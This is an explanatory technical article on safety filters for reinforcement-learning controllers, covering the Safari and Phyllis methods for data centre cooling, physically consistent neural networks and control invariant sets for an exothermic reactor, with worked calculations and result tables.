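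So a copied policy only postpones the dangerous part of learning. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses offline learning, which derives a policy from logged data rather than from exploration on the plant. Safari, by contrast, lets the agent explore and checks each action in its second stage.

### A forecast with one unknown number

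The check uses the general energy balance for a heated volume, divided by the heat capacity and without the leak through the walls:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{f}{\rho V}\,(T_{\text{in}} - T) + \frac{P}{\alpha V} .$$

Here $f$ is the airflow in kilograms per second, $T_{\text{in}}$ is the supply air temperature, $V$ is the hall's volume and $\rho$ is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. $P$ is the power of the servers, and the equation treats all of it as heat. $\alpha$ is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of the hall's air by one degree.

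When the temperature has settled, this becomes

$$T_{\text{zone}} = T_{\text{supply}} + \frac{\rho P}{\alpha f} .$$

Everything on the right-hand side except $\alpha$ is a measurement, a setting or a known property of air. In theory $\alpha$ equals $\rho c_p$, which turns the last term into $P/(f c_p)$, but Wang and colleagues fit it to the old controller's records. Suppose the records show 80 kilowatts of server power, 10 kilograms of air per second, supply air at 13 °C and a hall at 21 °C. Then $\alpha = 1.2 \times 80 / (10 \times 8) = 1.2$ kilojoules per cubic metre per degree. A single safe record is enough to determine $\alpha$, though averaging over many reduces the effect of noise.

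Fitting $\alpha$ also compensates for heat that the equation leaves out. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* distinguishes equations with unknown parameters from equations with missing terms, such as sunlight through windows or the body heat of staff, and suggests that a machine-learning model could learn the missing part. Safari has no such model. If lamps add 4 kilowatts to the 80 in the example, the hall warms by a little more than 8 degrees and the fitted $\alpha$ is about 5% lower. The forecast temperature is then slightly too high at higher server loads, which is the safer error, and slightly too low at lower loads.

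### Finding the nearest safe action

If the forecast for the agent's action is above 32 °C, Safari projects the action. Write $T_a$ and $f_a$ for the settings that the agent proposed and $T^*$ and $f^*$ for the corrected ones. As in the linear layer, the shortest correction is perpendicular to the boundary, which gives the conditions

$$T^* - T_a + \lambda = 0, \qquad f^* - f_a - \lambda\,\frac{\rho P}{\alpha f^{*2}} = 0, \qquad T^* + \frac{\rho P}{\alpha f^*} = 32 .$$

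The system has three equations and three unknowns, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the temperature limit constrains the solution. Unlike the linear layer, Safari uses the slope at the corrected airflow, $-\rho P/(\alpha f^{*2})$, so curvature causes no error.

A hall has 100 kilowatts of server heat, and $\alpha = \rho c_p$, with $c_p = 1.006$ kilojoules per kilogram per degree. The agent proposes supply air at 24 °C and 10 kilograms per second. The temperature rise is $100/(1.006 \times 10) = 9.94$ degrees, so the hall would settle near 33.9 °C, above the 32 °C limit. The first condition gives $\lambda = 24 - T^*$ and the third gives $T^* = 32 - 99.4/f^*$. Substituting both into the second leaves one equation for the airflow. Its solution is $f^* \approx 10.9$, which gives $T^* \approx 22.9$. The filter therefore makes the supply air 1.1 degrees colder and increases the airflow by 0.9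 kilograms per second.

Which action is "nearest" depends on the units, because the calculation adds squared degrees to squared kilograms per second. If airflow is measured in kilograms per minute, the same change in flow counts as 60 times larger, so the filter avoids changing the airflow. In tonnes per minute, the change adds almost nothing to the distance.

| Unit of airflow | Corrected supply temperature | Corrected airflow | Forecast | Fan power compared with the proposal |
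|---|---|---|---|---|
| kg per second | 22.9 °C | 10.9 kg/s | 32.0 °C | +30% |
| kg per minute | 22.1 °C | 10.0 kg/s | 32.0 °C | No change |
| tonnes per minute | 24.0 °C | 12.4 kg/s | 32.0 °C | +91% |

The last column assumes that fan power grows with the cube of fan speed and that airflow is proportional to speed. All three corrections are equally safe according to the formula, but their running costs differ. The first two also need colder air, so the chiller has to work harder. Wang and colleagues minimise the plain distance because they want to preserve what the agent has learned. An engineer who cared more about electricity could weight each setting by the cost of changing it.

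Looking one period ahead is usually enough in this hall because the cooling has so much spare capacity. At the strongest cooling in the simulation, 15 kilograms per second of supply air at 10 °C, the formula gives a safe temperature for any server load up to about 330 kilowatts. As long as the cooling equipment works and the load stays below that, every safe state has a safe action.

### Three versions and what each one assumes

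Version 1 uses the settled formula. It assumes that the hall reaches its final temperature within 15 minutes, that the cooling equipment follows its settings exactly, and that the server load changes only at the start of a control period. The agent picks its action before the load for the coming period is known, so the controller waits briefly, measures the new load and then corrects the action.

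The air temperature settles quickly. In a hall of 1,000 cubic metres with an airflow of 10 kilograms per second, the gap between the air temperature and its final value shrinks by 63% every two minutes. The chiller, water loops and air conditioners are slower, and their controls may take longer than one control period to reach a new setting. Forecasting the supply air exactly would require a model of the whole cooling system, which Wang and colleagues rejected as too much work.

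Version 2 therefore drops the assumption that the hall has settled and solves the energy balance over time. If the hall starts the period at $T_k$ and would finally settle at $W$, its temperature after $t$ seconds is

$$T(t) = W + (T_k - W)\,e^{-f t/(\rho V)} .$$

This still assumes that the supply air reaches its new setting at once. To reduce that error, version 2 uses the average of $T(t)$ over the period as its forecast. A short set of equations no longer gives the nearest safe action, so version 2 looks for it with a grid search over supply temperature and airflow. The search takes at most 0.2 seconds because there are only two settings to vary.

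Using the average makes the filter stricter when the hall is already hot. Suppose the 1,000-cubic-metre hall starts at 36 °C, and a proposed action supplying 10 kilograms of air per second would let it settle at 31.5 °C. Version 1 approves the action, but Version 2 forecasts an average of 32.1 °C and requires more cooling.

An action can also pass the check on average temperature and still leave the hall too hot at the end of the period. If the hall starts at 24 °C and the agent proposes supply air at 23 °C and 10 kilograms per second, the average is 31.7 °C and the action passes, but the same equation gives a final temperature of 32.9 °C. In a real plant the supply air would take time to warm up, so the hall might end the period cooler than that. If it did reach 32.9 °C, the filter would intervene in the next period.

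Version 3 also stops assuming that the load stays constant, because server power can jump a minute after the controller has set the cooling. In the worked example, a 10% rise in load after the correction would bring the hall to 32.9 °C. Version 3 searches past records for every 15-minute stretch that began at the present load and takes the highest load seen at each minute. It then solves the energy balance using these maximum loads. The forecast temperature is usually too high, so the filter cools more than it needs to.

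### Why a neural network failed on the same records

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the energy balance in the filter with an LSTM, a type of neural network for time-ordered data. It predicted the next state from a proposed action and the states and actions of the past 20 periods. They trained it on three sets of simulated data: the conventional controller's records, the results of random actions, and the results of random actions clipped to stay marginally safe. The test data came from random states, including unsafe ones.

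The network trained on fully random data had an average error below 0.5 °C. Training on either of the safer sets gave a high error, because the network predicted transitions to unsafe states poorly. An operator would therefore have to overheat the hall to collect the data for an accurate network.

The energy balance needed only the conventional controller's records. Version 2, which solved it over time, had an average error below 0.9 °C. Version 1, which used the settled formula, was less accurate than version 2 but more accurate than the linear model fitted to the same records. The network trained on random data was the most accurate, so the physical formula has an advantage only when there are no unsafe data to train on, as should be the case on a real plant.

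The difference arises because training has to determine thousands of weights in a network but only $\alpha$ in the energy balance. The conventional controller holds the hall near one temperature, mainly by adjusting the supply air, so its records probably contain little evidence of what happens when the airflow drops sharply. Many settings of the network's weights fit these safe records equally well but give different predictions at 35 °C. The energy balance already has the load in the numerator and the airflow in the denominator, and $\alpha$ has the same value above and below the limit. A network also gives no warning when a state is unlike those in its training records. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that it will produce an output even for a state that could never occur.

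The test favours the formula in one respect, because EnergyPlus also models the hall as a single well-mixed volume that obeys an energy balance, though it adds a detailed cooling system and heat from lighting. The formula's errors in the test therefore reflect slow equipment and neglected heat. In a hall that heats unevenly, the structure of the equation would also be wrong, and the test does not measure the resulting error.

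### Violations with five methods

Wang and colleagues then let agents learn for 50 days under each of five forms of protection. The fallback method switched to full cooling after a sensor measured more than 32 °C in the hall. The linear layer followed the design of Dalal and colleagues, with 32 neurons in each of three layers. The tests covered the chilled-water system and a direct-expansion system, which cools the air by evaporating refrigerant in a coil, without water loops. The numbers of violations in the table are relative to reward shaping, which is set to 100 for each system. "Size" is the third quartile, so three quarters of violations exceeded the limit by less than this amount.

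| Method | Chilled water: number | Chilled water: size | Direct expansion: number | Direct expansion: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 100 | 14.5 °C | 100 | 9.1 °C |
| Fallback after a violation | about 70 | 7.6 °C | about 65 | 8.0 °C |
| Linear layer | about 100 | 2.3 °C | about 110 | 2.7 °C |
| Safari, version 1 | about 90 | 1.5 °C | about 140 | 2.4 °C |
| Safari, version 2 | 1 | 0.8 °C | 5.5 | 1.0 °C |

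In the chilled-water hall, version 2 had five violations, against about 500 with reward shaping. The methods in the middle rows differ mainly in the size of their violations. The linear layer allowed about as many violations as reward shaping, but they were far smaller. Version 1 had the right physical formula but still violated the limit hundreds of times. In the direct-expansion hall, it did so more often than the agent with no filter.

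A projection replaces an unsafe action with one predicted to bring the hall to exactly 32 °C, so any forecast that is slightly too low produces a small violation. Wang and colleagues take the high number of violations with direct expansion cooling as a sign that the temperature in that hall is further from settled at the end of a period. The energy balance alone reduced the size of violations, and tracking the temperature over time reduced their number. The grid search may also have helped a little, since the nearest safe point on a grid usually lies just inside the limit.

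The fallback method waited for a violation before applying the strongest cooling available. It had fewer violations than the linear layer, but a quarter of them exceeded the limit by more than 7.6 degrees in one system and 8 degrees in the other. Waiting let the hall heat under the agent's action for up to 15 minutes before the fallback acted.

During the test year, version 2 used 26.4% less power than the conventional controller in Singapore's climate and 22.7% less in Chicago's. With direct expansion cooling in Singapore, it saved 26.6%. Version 1 saved about the same. In another simulation by Wang and colleagues, one agent ran two halls with targets of 21 and 23 °C. The saving fell to 18 or 19%, and the temperature of each hall varied more than in the single-hall tests. In both halls, at least half of the violations with version 2 were smaller than 1 °C.

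These savings are near the top of the range of roughly 7 to 27% that Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) report for learned cooling control in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*. They also found that 18 of the 28 control studies they examined relied on simulation alone, and that no one has published a re-run of the field's headline results on shared benchmarks. Savings depend heavily on the baseline controller, so 26% here and 10% elsewhere do not establish that Safari is the better method. The violation counts are easier to interpret because all five methods ran in the same hall with the same weather and load.

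### A real workload and the price of protection

A load that changes four times a day at fixed hours is easy to forecast. For a harder test, Wang and colleagues used six days of records from a data centre with 4,000 servers, in which the load could change every minute. Version 3 learned its worst recorded rises from the first four days. The test replayed the last two days repeatedly.

| Controller | Total power | Violations | Smallest quarter below | Half below | Three quarters below |
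|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.69 kW | Not reported | – | – | – |
| Reward shaping | 79.48 kW | 3,446 | 1.86 °C | 4.46 °C | 7.13 °C |
| Safari, version 2 | 81.27 kW | 42 | 0.42 °C | 0.65 °C | 1.31 °C |
| Safari, version 3 | 82.22 kW | 18 | 0.14 °C | 0.34 °C | 0.73 °C |

The last three columns give the size of the violations. Version 3 had 99.5% fewer violations than reward shaping, and its typical violation was a third of a degree, compared with four and a half degrees for reward shaping. The counts are given without the number of control periods, so they can be used to rank the methods but not to calculate a rate per day.

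With this protection, version 2 used about 2.3% more power than reward shaping, and version 3 used $82.22/79.48 - 1$, or about 3.4%, more. Compared with the conventional controller, reward shaping saved 31.2 kilowatts and version 3 saved 28.5, so the protection gave up about 9% of the saving. Version 3 used just under 1 kilowatt more than version 2 and removed 24 of the remaining 42 violations.

An operator would probably accept the extra power use, but some of the 3.4% could be chance. Wang and colleagues give one power value per method and no spread between training runs, and in their earlier tests the average power varied from one agent to another.

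### Why 18 violations remained

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the randomness of the server load. The forecast relies on the steepest rise in four days of records, so a steeper rise on the fifth or sixth day would make it wrong. Because the test repeated the same two days, a single such rise could account for several of the 18 violations.

Two features of the design also cause violations. Version 3 still assumes that the supply air reaches its setting immediately, so its forecast is too low whenever the equipment takes a long time to deliver colder air. The filter also uses the limit itself as its target, with no margin, so forecast errors lead to violations of similar size. The time-dependent energy balance had an average error of just under 0.9 °C in the extrapolation test, and the sizes of the violations in both tables are consistent with this.

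The simplest remedy would be to set the filter's limit slightly below the real one. Three quarters of version 3's violations were smaller than 0.73 degrees, so a filter with a limit of 31 °C might have prevented most of them. With that limit, the corrected action in the worked example would be 22.2 °C and 11.4 kilograms per second, and fan power would be 46% above the agent's proposal instead of 30%. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so the effect on annual energy use is unknown.

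They propose a physical backup instead. Data centres usually have spare air conditioners that start when another unit fails. An operator could add a duct that carries cold air from a spare unit to the hot part of the hall, and monitor the temperature every second rather than every 15 minutes. The spare unit would switch on when the air came close to the limit, regardless of the forecast. Safari would handle nearly every case beforehand, so the spare unit would rarely run and its energy use would be negligible. This backup, too, is untested. It would protect the hall against forecast errors, but only if the spare unit started in time.

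## Data halls that change or heat unevenly

Safari's energy balance uses a single temperature for the whole hall. Real halls have hot spots, and operators change the halls by adding servers or rebuilding the airflow. The hot spots and the changes both increase the filter's model error.

### A temperature map from five patterns

Computational fluid dynamics can predict hot spots by dividing a hall into small cells and solving the equations for airflow and energy in each one. Wang and colleagues' simulated hall has 299 servers, one air conditioner and 396,032 cells. Solving the equations takes far too long for a filter that may have to compare many actions at the start of a control period.

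The fourth version of Safari therefore uses proper orthogonal decomposition, which writes a temperature map as an average map plus a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns:

$$T = T_{\text{avg}} + \beta_1\phi_1 + \beta_2\phi_2 + \dots + \beta_5\phi_5 .$$

Here $T$ lists the temperatures in all the cells, each $\phi_i$ is a pattern and each $\beta_i$ is its weight. The method extracts the patterns from simulated maps so that a few patterns reproduce most of the variation. Wang and colleagues used 96 simulated maps and kept five patterns, so the filter has to predict only five weights.

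Suppose the average map gives 28, 29 and 30 °C at three sensors. One pattern, (1, 1, 1), warms all of them equally, and another, (−1, 0, 1), shifts heat from the first sensor to the third. With weights of 2 and 1.5, the forecast is 28.5, 31 and 33.5 °C. The mean is 31 °C, so a filter that checked only the mean would accept the action under a 32 °C limit, even though the third sensor would be 1.5 °C over the limit.

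Wang and colleagues tried two ways of predicting the weights from the cooling settings, the server power and the servers' own airflow. The first, a linear formula, makes every sensor's forecast linear in the action, so the filter can use the linear safety layer's closed-form projection and correct for the sensor with the largest $\lambda$.

The other method uses a small neural network and a numerical search for the nearest safe action. Its average error was 0.46 °C, compared with 0.54 °C for the linear formula. The network did better in the hot aisle, where unequal servers heat the air unevenly. The linear formula was more accurate in the cold aisle, where the servers draw in air, because panels around the hot aisle kept exhaust air out and the temperature simply followed the air conditioner's settings.

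These errors measure how closely five patterns reproduce a simulation, so they leave out any difference between the simulation and a real building. Both forecasts also assume that temperatures settle within the control period, an assumption that led to hundreds of violations with version 1.

### Violations and savings with several sensors

This test instead limited how much the servers could heat the air, which could leave them at most 20 degrees hotter than the supply air. In the settled energy balance, this difference is $\dot Q_{\text{gen}}/(\dot m\,c_p)$, so colder supply air hardly changes it and the filter mostly has to increase the airflow. With all 299 servers at their rated 1 kilowatt, the hall needs about 14.9 kilograms per second. The limit does not cap the temperature itself, since supply air at 25 °C could still leave the servers at 45 °C.

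During a month of learning, the linear version violated the limit a few times, and three quarters of its violations were smaller than 1 degree. The network version kept the largest temperature difference within 20 degrees almost all the time. Wang and colleagues show the spread of temperature differences but don't count the violations, so these results are hard to compare with the five violations of version 2 in the simpler hall.

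The benchmark was a PID controller, the standard kind of feedback controller, which adjusts cooling according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Both filtered agents used about 14% less power than the PID controller in a month of testing. An agent trained only to save energy used about 15% less, but it often violated the limit while learning. Filtering therefore increased power use by around 1%. Some of the 14% saving may come from the PID controller's conservative target, a difference of 18 degrees. Holding 18 degrees instead of 20 takes 11% more air and, by the cube law for fans, 37% more fan power.

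### When operators change the hall

During a planned cooling upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore in October 2023, a wrong manual setting in the chilled-water system overheated the site and disrupted banking services (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *DCoPilot*). Even a successful upgrade can make a learned policy perform worse. In *Phyllis*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in a simulated hall with 100 servers, then added more servers on the third and sixth days. The temperature drifted from its 27 °C target, and the agent eventually used more power than PID control.

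The energy balance is easier to update for new servers than the policy is, because server power is one of its inputs. An extra 50 kilowatts only changes the value of that input. But the balance predicts only heat. The agent's reward also depends on how much electricity the fans, pumps and chiller use, which has to be measured in the changed hall.

Phyllis is a procedure for making those measurements safely and retraining the agent with them. It prepares a transition model before any change happens. After a change, it explores briefly under a filter, then fits models of power use and of the remaining temperature error. It trains the agent in those models, then lets it continue learning on the plant. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* later recommended the same order, using physics to supervise the exploration and the collected data to fit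 the power models.

### A network that learns from an equation

For a well-mixed hall, the transition model is a neural network that takes the starting temperature, server power, airflow, supply temperature and elapsed time $t$, and outputs a temperature $\hat T(t)$. Training minimises

$$\text{average of}\;\Big(\frac{d\hat T}{dt} - H\Big)^2 \;+\; \text{average of}\;\big(\hat T(0) - T_k\big)^2 ,$$

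where $H$ is the right-hand side of the energy balance and $T_k$ is the chosen starting temperature. The first term penalises the network for warming or cooling at a rate that the balance does not allow. The second makes it start from the correct temperature.

Neither term uses measurements from the plant. The designer picks the inputs: hall temperatures from 20 to 35 °C, supply air from 10 to 25 °C, airflows from 5 to 15 kilograms per second and server power from 60 to 180 kilowatts. The network can therefore learn about a hall at 35 °C without anyone heating one to that temperature. Engineers can estimate the equation's constants, such as the share of hot air that flows back to the server inlets, from old records.

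Wang and colleagues train a network to imitate a known equation to get slopes, which measure how the forecast changes with each setting. A computer can calculate these quickly because the network is differentiable. Without slopes, the filter has to try many actions on a grid. With 50 values per setting, an air conditioner with two settings has 2,500 combinations, and four air conditioners have about 39 trillion. For a single well-mixed hall with constant settings, though, the exact exponential solution is differentiable too. The network is more useful when the equations have no such solution.

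Where air does not mix well, Phyllis uses proper orthogonal decomposition again, with five patterns and a Gaussian process to predict their weights.

### Projection in two steps

After an upgrade, the agent explores for 96 control periods, or one day. It first picks random settings so that the data cover a wide range, then follows its old policy. The filter checks every action.

If the forecast is outside the allowed range, the filter linearises the network around the proposed action and uses a quadratic programme to find the closest action that meets the linearised limits. It then searches near that solution with the full network, which removes most of the error due to curvature.

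The earlier example of a hall with 100 kilowatts of server heat shows the size of this error when the settled formula replaces the network. The agent proposes 24 °C and 10 kilograms per second, which would lead to 33.9 °C. The linear step changes this to 23.0 °C and 11.0 kilograms per second, for which the formula predicts 32.1 °C, slightly over the limit. A local search then only has to move to 22.9 °C and 10.9 kilograms per second to bring the prediction down to 32.0 °C. The linear step's error is larger for proposals further from the safe region.

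In tests during the first exploration, the linear step alone left larger violations than a full grid search or the two-step method. The two-step method was much faster than the grid search. Both methods would be fast enough with only two settings and 15 minutes between decisions, so the difference in speed matters mainly for halls with many air conditioners.

The filter also has the least information about the changed hall on the first day, because no correction for its errors exists yet. Wang and colleagues suggest tightening the temperature limits slightly for that day.

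### Power models and a residual correction

A day of exploration gives only 96 records, too few to train a large network to predict power use from scratch. Phyllis therefore uses short formulas from engineering. A cubic polynomial is enough for fans and pumps. Phyllis models server power as a quadratic function of processor use and inlet temperature, with six unknown coefficients.

The chiller is the most complicated machine in the system. Its coefficient of performance (COP) is the heat it removes divided by the electricity it uses. Phyllis fits the COP as a quadratic function of supply temperature and airflow, again with six coefficients, and applies an energy balance:

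$$P_{\text{chiller}} = \frac{P_{\text{servers}} + P_{\text{fans}}}{\text{COP}} .$$

If the servers and the air conditioner's fans release a total of 150 kilowatts of heat and the COP is 5, the chiller uses 30 kilowatts of electricity. In principle, six good records are enough to fit six coefficients, so 96 records allow for some noise.

The same records correct the temperature forecast. Phyllis writes the transition model as $F = F_p + F_d$, where $F_p$ is the network trained on the energy balance and $F_d$ is a second network for whatever the balance misses, such as outside air leaking in. This second part is a residual model. Training minimises

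$$\text{average of}\;(T_{\text{measured}} - F)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert F_d\rVert^2 .$$

The last term keeps the correction small, so that $F_p$ accounts for as much of the data as possible. Without this term, $F_d$ could fit the 96 records by itself and extrapolate as badly as any other network.

On randomly sampled test data, the combined model had an average error of 0.7 °C. A group of ordinary networks trained on historical data extrapolated poorly. Unlike the Gaussian process in RL-CBF, the residual network doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so the filter can't account for how reliable each correction is.

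The agent next practises inside the fitted models, where overheating does no harm. For the well-mixed hall, fitting took about 4 seconds and practice took 41 seconds. Practice took 19 minutes for the hall with uneven temperatures. The agent then returns to the plant for fine-tuning. The published algorithm lists the filter only for the exploration day, so safety during fine-tuning seems to depend on how good the policy learned in the models is.

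### What Phyllis achieved after two upgrades

Wang and colleagues simulated two upgrades. In one, a well-mixed hall received new servers twice over six weeks. In the other, a hall with 299 servers received panels around its hot aisle on day 21. The other learning methods in the table include plain fine-tuning, a network that grows with each change, and an agent that practises in models without physics. "Violation" is the average number of degrees outside the allowed range.

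| Upgrade | Allowed range | Violation compared with other learning methods | Power compared with PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| New servers | Hall air at 26–28 °C | 54 to 74% lower | 13.8% less in total |
| Hot-aisle panels | Server inlets at 18–27 °C | 90 to 91% lower | 5.7% less for cooling |

The two savings measure different things, although the summary of the work combines them into one range of 5.7% to 13.8%. Cooling used a little over a third of the second hall's power, so if server power stayed the same, the saving there was about 2% of the hall's total power.

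Phyllis adapted about 8 to 10 times faster than fine-tuning. In the second hall, it learned within a day to follow the daily rise and fall in server load, while the fine-tuned agent supplied too much cold air and took about 15 days to learn the same pattern. The fine-tuned agent needed about 8 more days to adapt after the panels went in. By then, no method still violated the limits, because the panels kept hot exhaust air away from the server inlets.

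Wang and colleagues report a largest overshoot of 0.74 °C but do not say which hall it occurred in or how long it lasted. Their violation charts show daily averages, which can hide short peaks. An hour at 3 °C over the limit adds only 0.125 °C to the day's average. In the first hall, 28.5 °C counts as a violation but does not endanger the servers.

A version of Phyllis with the physics-based filter but no power models or practice had about as few violations as the full method in the first hall, but it used more power. The filter therefore provides most of the safety, and the practice provides part of the energy saving. PID control also kept violations low throughout, so Phyllis's main advantage over PID is its lower power use.

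### Physics as a penalty or as structure

Phyllis includes the energy balance as a penalty during training, which makes $F_p$ a physics-informed neural network in the usual sense but doesn't guarantee that its predictions satisfy the balance. Training makes the average deviation small, but for some inputs the network can still predict that more cold air warms the hall. The residual network is even less constrained, since only its size is restricted.

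Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, build part of the physics into the network's structure instead. For a heated or cooled room, the next temperature is

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + f(D_k, x_k) + a\,u_k - b\,(T_k - T_k^{\text{out}}) - c\,(T_k - T_k^{\text{next}}) .$$

The heating power is $u_k$, which is negative for cooling, and the last two terms are heat lost to the outside and to the room next door. The network $f$ receives $x_k$ (sunlight and the time of day) and a running quantity $D_k$ that it updates from those inputs alone. It doesn't receive the heating power, so it cannot cancel the heating's effect.

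The proof follows from this separation. One extra unit of heating raises the next temperature by $a$. At each later step, a fraction $b + c$ of the extra warmth leaks away, so after $j$ steps the effect is

$$a\,(1-b-c)^{\,j-1} .$$

This is positive whenever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and $b + c$ is less than 1, whatever the network has learned, so the model can't predict that heating cools the room, even in weather missing from its training data. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) extends these conditions to every zone of a building, including heat that passes through other zones and reaches a distant one several steps later.

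Di Natale and colleagues tested the design on a bedroom in an apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, using more than three years of data. An ordinary LSTM network had a lower average loss than their design on the training data (0.76 against 1.91) but a higher one on new data (2.17 against 1.78). In one example, the LSTM predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on. A filter that relied on such a model could turn the cooling down to lower the temperature.

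They also compared the network with a simple physical model of the room. After three days, the network's average error was 0.88 °C and the physical model's was 1.48 °C. After one hour, the physical model was more accurate, with an error of 0.19 °C compared with 0.31 °C for the network. A safety filter that looks 15 minutes ahead depends more on accuracy in the first hour, so this result favours the physical model.

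The guarantee covers the direction of an effect but not its size. A model that halves or doubles the effect of cooling still passes every consistency test, and doubling it would make a filter supply too little cold air. The guarantee also does not cover sunlight. Training does not enforce the conditions on $a$, $b$ and $c$. Di Natale and colleagues started from plausible values, which stayed positive in their experiments, but they warn that unrealistic starting values can produce a much worse model.

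### How far to trust the models

In *A sensor-driven physics-informed neural network for real-time occupant-centric space heating control*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and write that physical constraints alone do not guarantee that a physics-informed model will extrapolate reliably beyond the conditions it was trained on. They point out that networks that take time as an input, as the one in Phyllis does, can become tied to the starting conditions and heating sequences in their training data. Phyllis reduces this risk by training on many starting temperatures and restarting the clock every control period. Bai and colleagues instead drop time as an input and use sensor readings and their rates of change.

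Their network stayed within 1.85% of a detailed simulation in all validation cases. However, the equation in its penalty describes heat spreading through still air and omits air movement, which is hard to measure. The accuracy must therefore come largely from the training data, which included measurements and results from the same type of simulation. This shows an advantage of using the equation as a penalty, because the network can depart from it to fit the data. If the designers had built the equation into the network's structure, every prediction would have had to follow it, leaving out the moving air that cools a server hall.

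DCoPilot avoids exploration after an upgrade by training for it beforehand in simulation. Li and colleagues train agents for many combinations of server load and temperature limit. A second network, a hypernetwork, learns to produce the weights of a suitable policy for any combination in between. In a simulated 40-day run with changes on days 14 and 28, average violations stayed below 0.1 °C, while agents that had to retrain after each change had violations of up to 4 °C.

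The method works by interpolation, so it covers only loads and limits within the range it was trained on, and it assumes that the cooling equipment stays the same. Li and colleagues also expect problems where simulated airflow, heat transfer and equipment delays differ from real ones. Their policies learn the temperature limits only through reward shaping. For future work, they propose adding a safety layer such as Safari.

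## Keeping an exothermic chemical reactor controllable

Safari could protect the simulated data hall by looking one control period ahead because the hall had plenty of spare cooling. A reactor running an exothermic reaction, which releases heat, may lack that spare cooling. The reaction speeds up as the mixture warms, so a hotter reactor produces heat faster.

Suppose a reactor must stay below 380 K (about 107 °C). At 370 K, the reaction releases 110 kW of heat, but full cooling removes only 80 kW. The reactor is still below its limit, but it keeps warming, and each degree widens the gap between heat released and heat removed. Engineers call this thermal runaway. Unless the reactant runs out first, the reactor will cross its limit whatever the agent does.

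The table extends this invented example to other temperatures, assuming a constant reactant concentration, coolant at 290 K and a reaction rate that roughly doubles every 10 to 11 degrees.

| Temperature | Heat released | Heat removed at full cooling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 K | 57 kW | 70 kW | −13 kW |
| 364 K | 74 kW | 74 kW | 0 |
| 370 K | 110 kW | 80 kW | +30 kW |
| 380 K | 205 kW | 90 kW | +115 kW |

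Full cooling can lower the reactor's temperature only when it is below about 364 K, 16 degrees under the limit. A filter that checks only the next temperature does not detect this. If the contents need 1,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree and the agent acts every 6 seconds, the reactor at 370 K warms by about 0.2 degrees per period even at full cooling. The filter keeps approving actions until the temperature is just short of 380 K, when no safe action is left. The climb from 370 K takes just under three minutes.

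Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, therefore also count a state as unsafe if it is past the "point of no return", after which no action can prevent a violation. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from states that remain safe under a given policy, and gives limited actuation, such as a cooling system already at full power, as one reason a safe state may not stay safe.

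### The reactor's two equations

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, work with a simulated tank that holds 100 litres. Each minute, 100 litres of feed flow in and the same volume flows out. Inside, a reactant A turns irreversibly into a product. The state consists of the concentration $c_A$, in moles per litre, and the temperature $T$. The agent's action is the temperature $T_c$ of the coolant in a jacket around the tank. Two equations describe the plant:

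$$\frac{dc_A}{dt} = \frac{q}{V}(c_{Af}-c_A) - k\,c_A$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{-\Delta H}{\rho c_p}\,k\,c_A + \frac{UA}{V\rho c_p}(T_c-T) + \frac{q}{V}(T_f-T)$$

The first equation is the mass balance of the reactant. The flow $q$ through the volume $V$ brings in feed at concentration $c_{Af}$ and carries mixture out, and the reaction uses up reactant at a rate proportional to $k$. The second equation is the energy balance of this volume, divided by its heat capacity. Its three terms are the heat of reaction, the heat passing through the jacket wall and the effect of feed at temperature $T_f$. $\Delta H$ is the energy change per mole, negative for an exothermic reaction, and $UA$ measures how easily heat crosses the wall.

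The factor $k$ in both equations is the Arrhenius rate, $k = k_0\,e^{-E/(RT)}$. Molecules need at least the activation energy $E$ to react, and the exponential is roughly the fraction that have it at temperature $T$. Here $R$ is the universal gas constant, not the resistance of a wall. In this reactor $k_0$ is $7.2\times10^{10}$ per minute and $E/R$ is 8,750 K, so the rate is 0.70 per minute at 345 K, 1.00 at 350 K and 1.42 at 355 K, which means it roughly doubles over ten degrees.

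With the remaining constants filled in, the energy balance in degrees per minute is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 209\,k\,c_A + 2.09\,(T_c-T) + (350-T).$$

At 350 K and 0.5 moles per litre, with coolant at 300 K, the reaction heats the mixture by about 105 degrees per minute and the jacket cools it at the same rate, so the temperature holds steady. If the temperature rises by one degree, the reaction adds another 7.5 degrees per minute, while the feed and the jacket together remove only 3.1 more. The drift grows unless the controller responds with colder coolant. In a server hall, by contrast, the heat source does not depend on the air temperature, so a small drift dies out by itself.

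Bo and colleagues require the reactor temperature to stay between 345 and 355 K and the concentration between 0 and 1 mole per litre. The coolant can be anywhere from 285 to 315 K. A reactor at 350 K and 0.8 moles per litre is in the middle of the permitted temperature range, but no available coolant temperature can keep it within the limits. Even with the coldest coolant, the equations give a reactor temperature of about 354 K after 6 seconds and above 355 K within another two seconds. With warmer coolant, the reactor would exceed the limit sooner.

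### States from which a rescue exists

A control invariant set excludes such states. Write the transition model as $s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k)$. A set $\Omega$ of safe states is control invariant if, for every state $s_k$ in $\Omega$, some allowed action $a_k$ keeps $s_{k+1}$ in $\Omega$. Choosing such an action at every step keeps the plant in $\Omega$ indefinitely. The shield for the hot-water tank used the same idea when it prevented the valve from opening above 93 litres.

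The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, so every plant has a largest such set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy can keep the plant safe forever if it starts outside this set. If some policy could, the states the plant passed through would form another control invariant set. Adding them to the largest set would then give a larger control invariant set, which is a contradiction.

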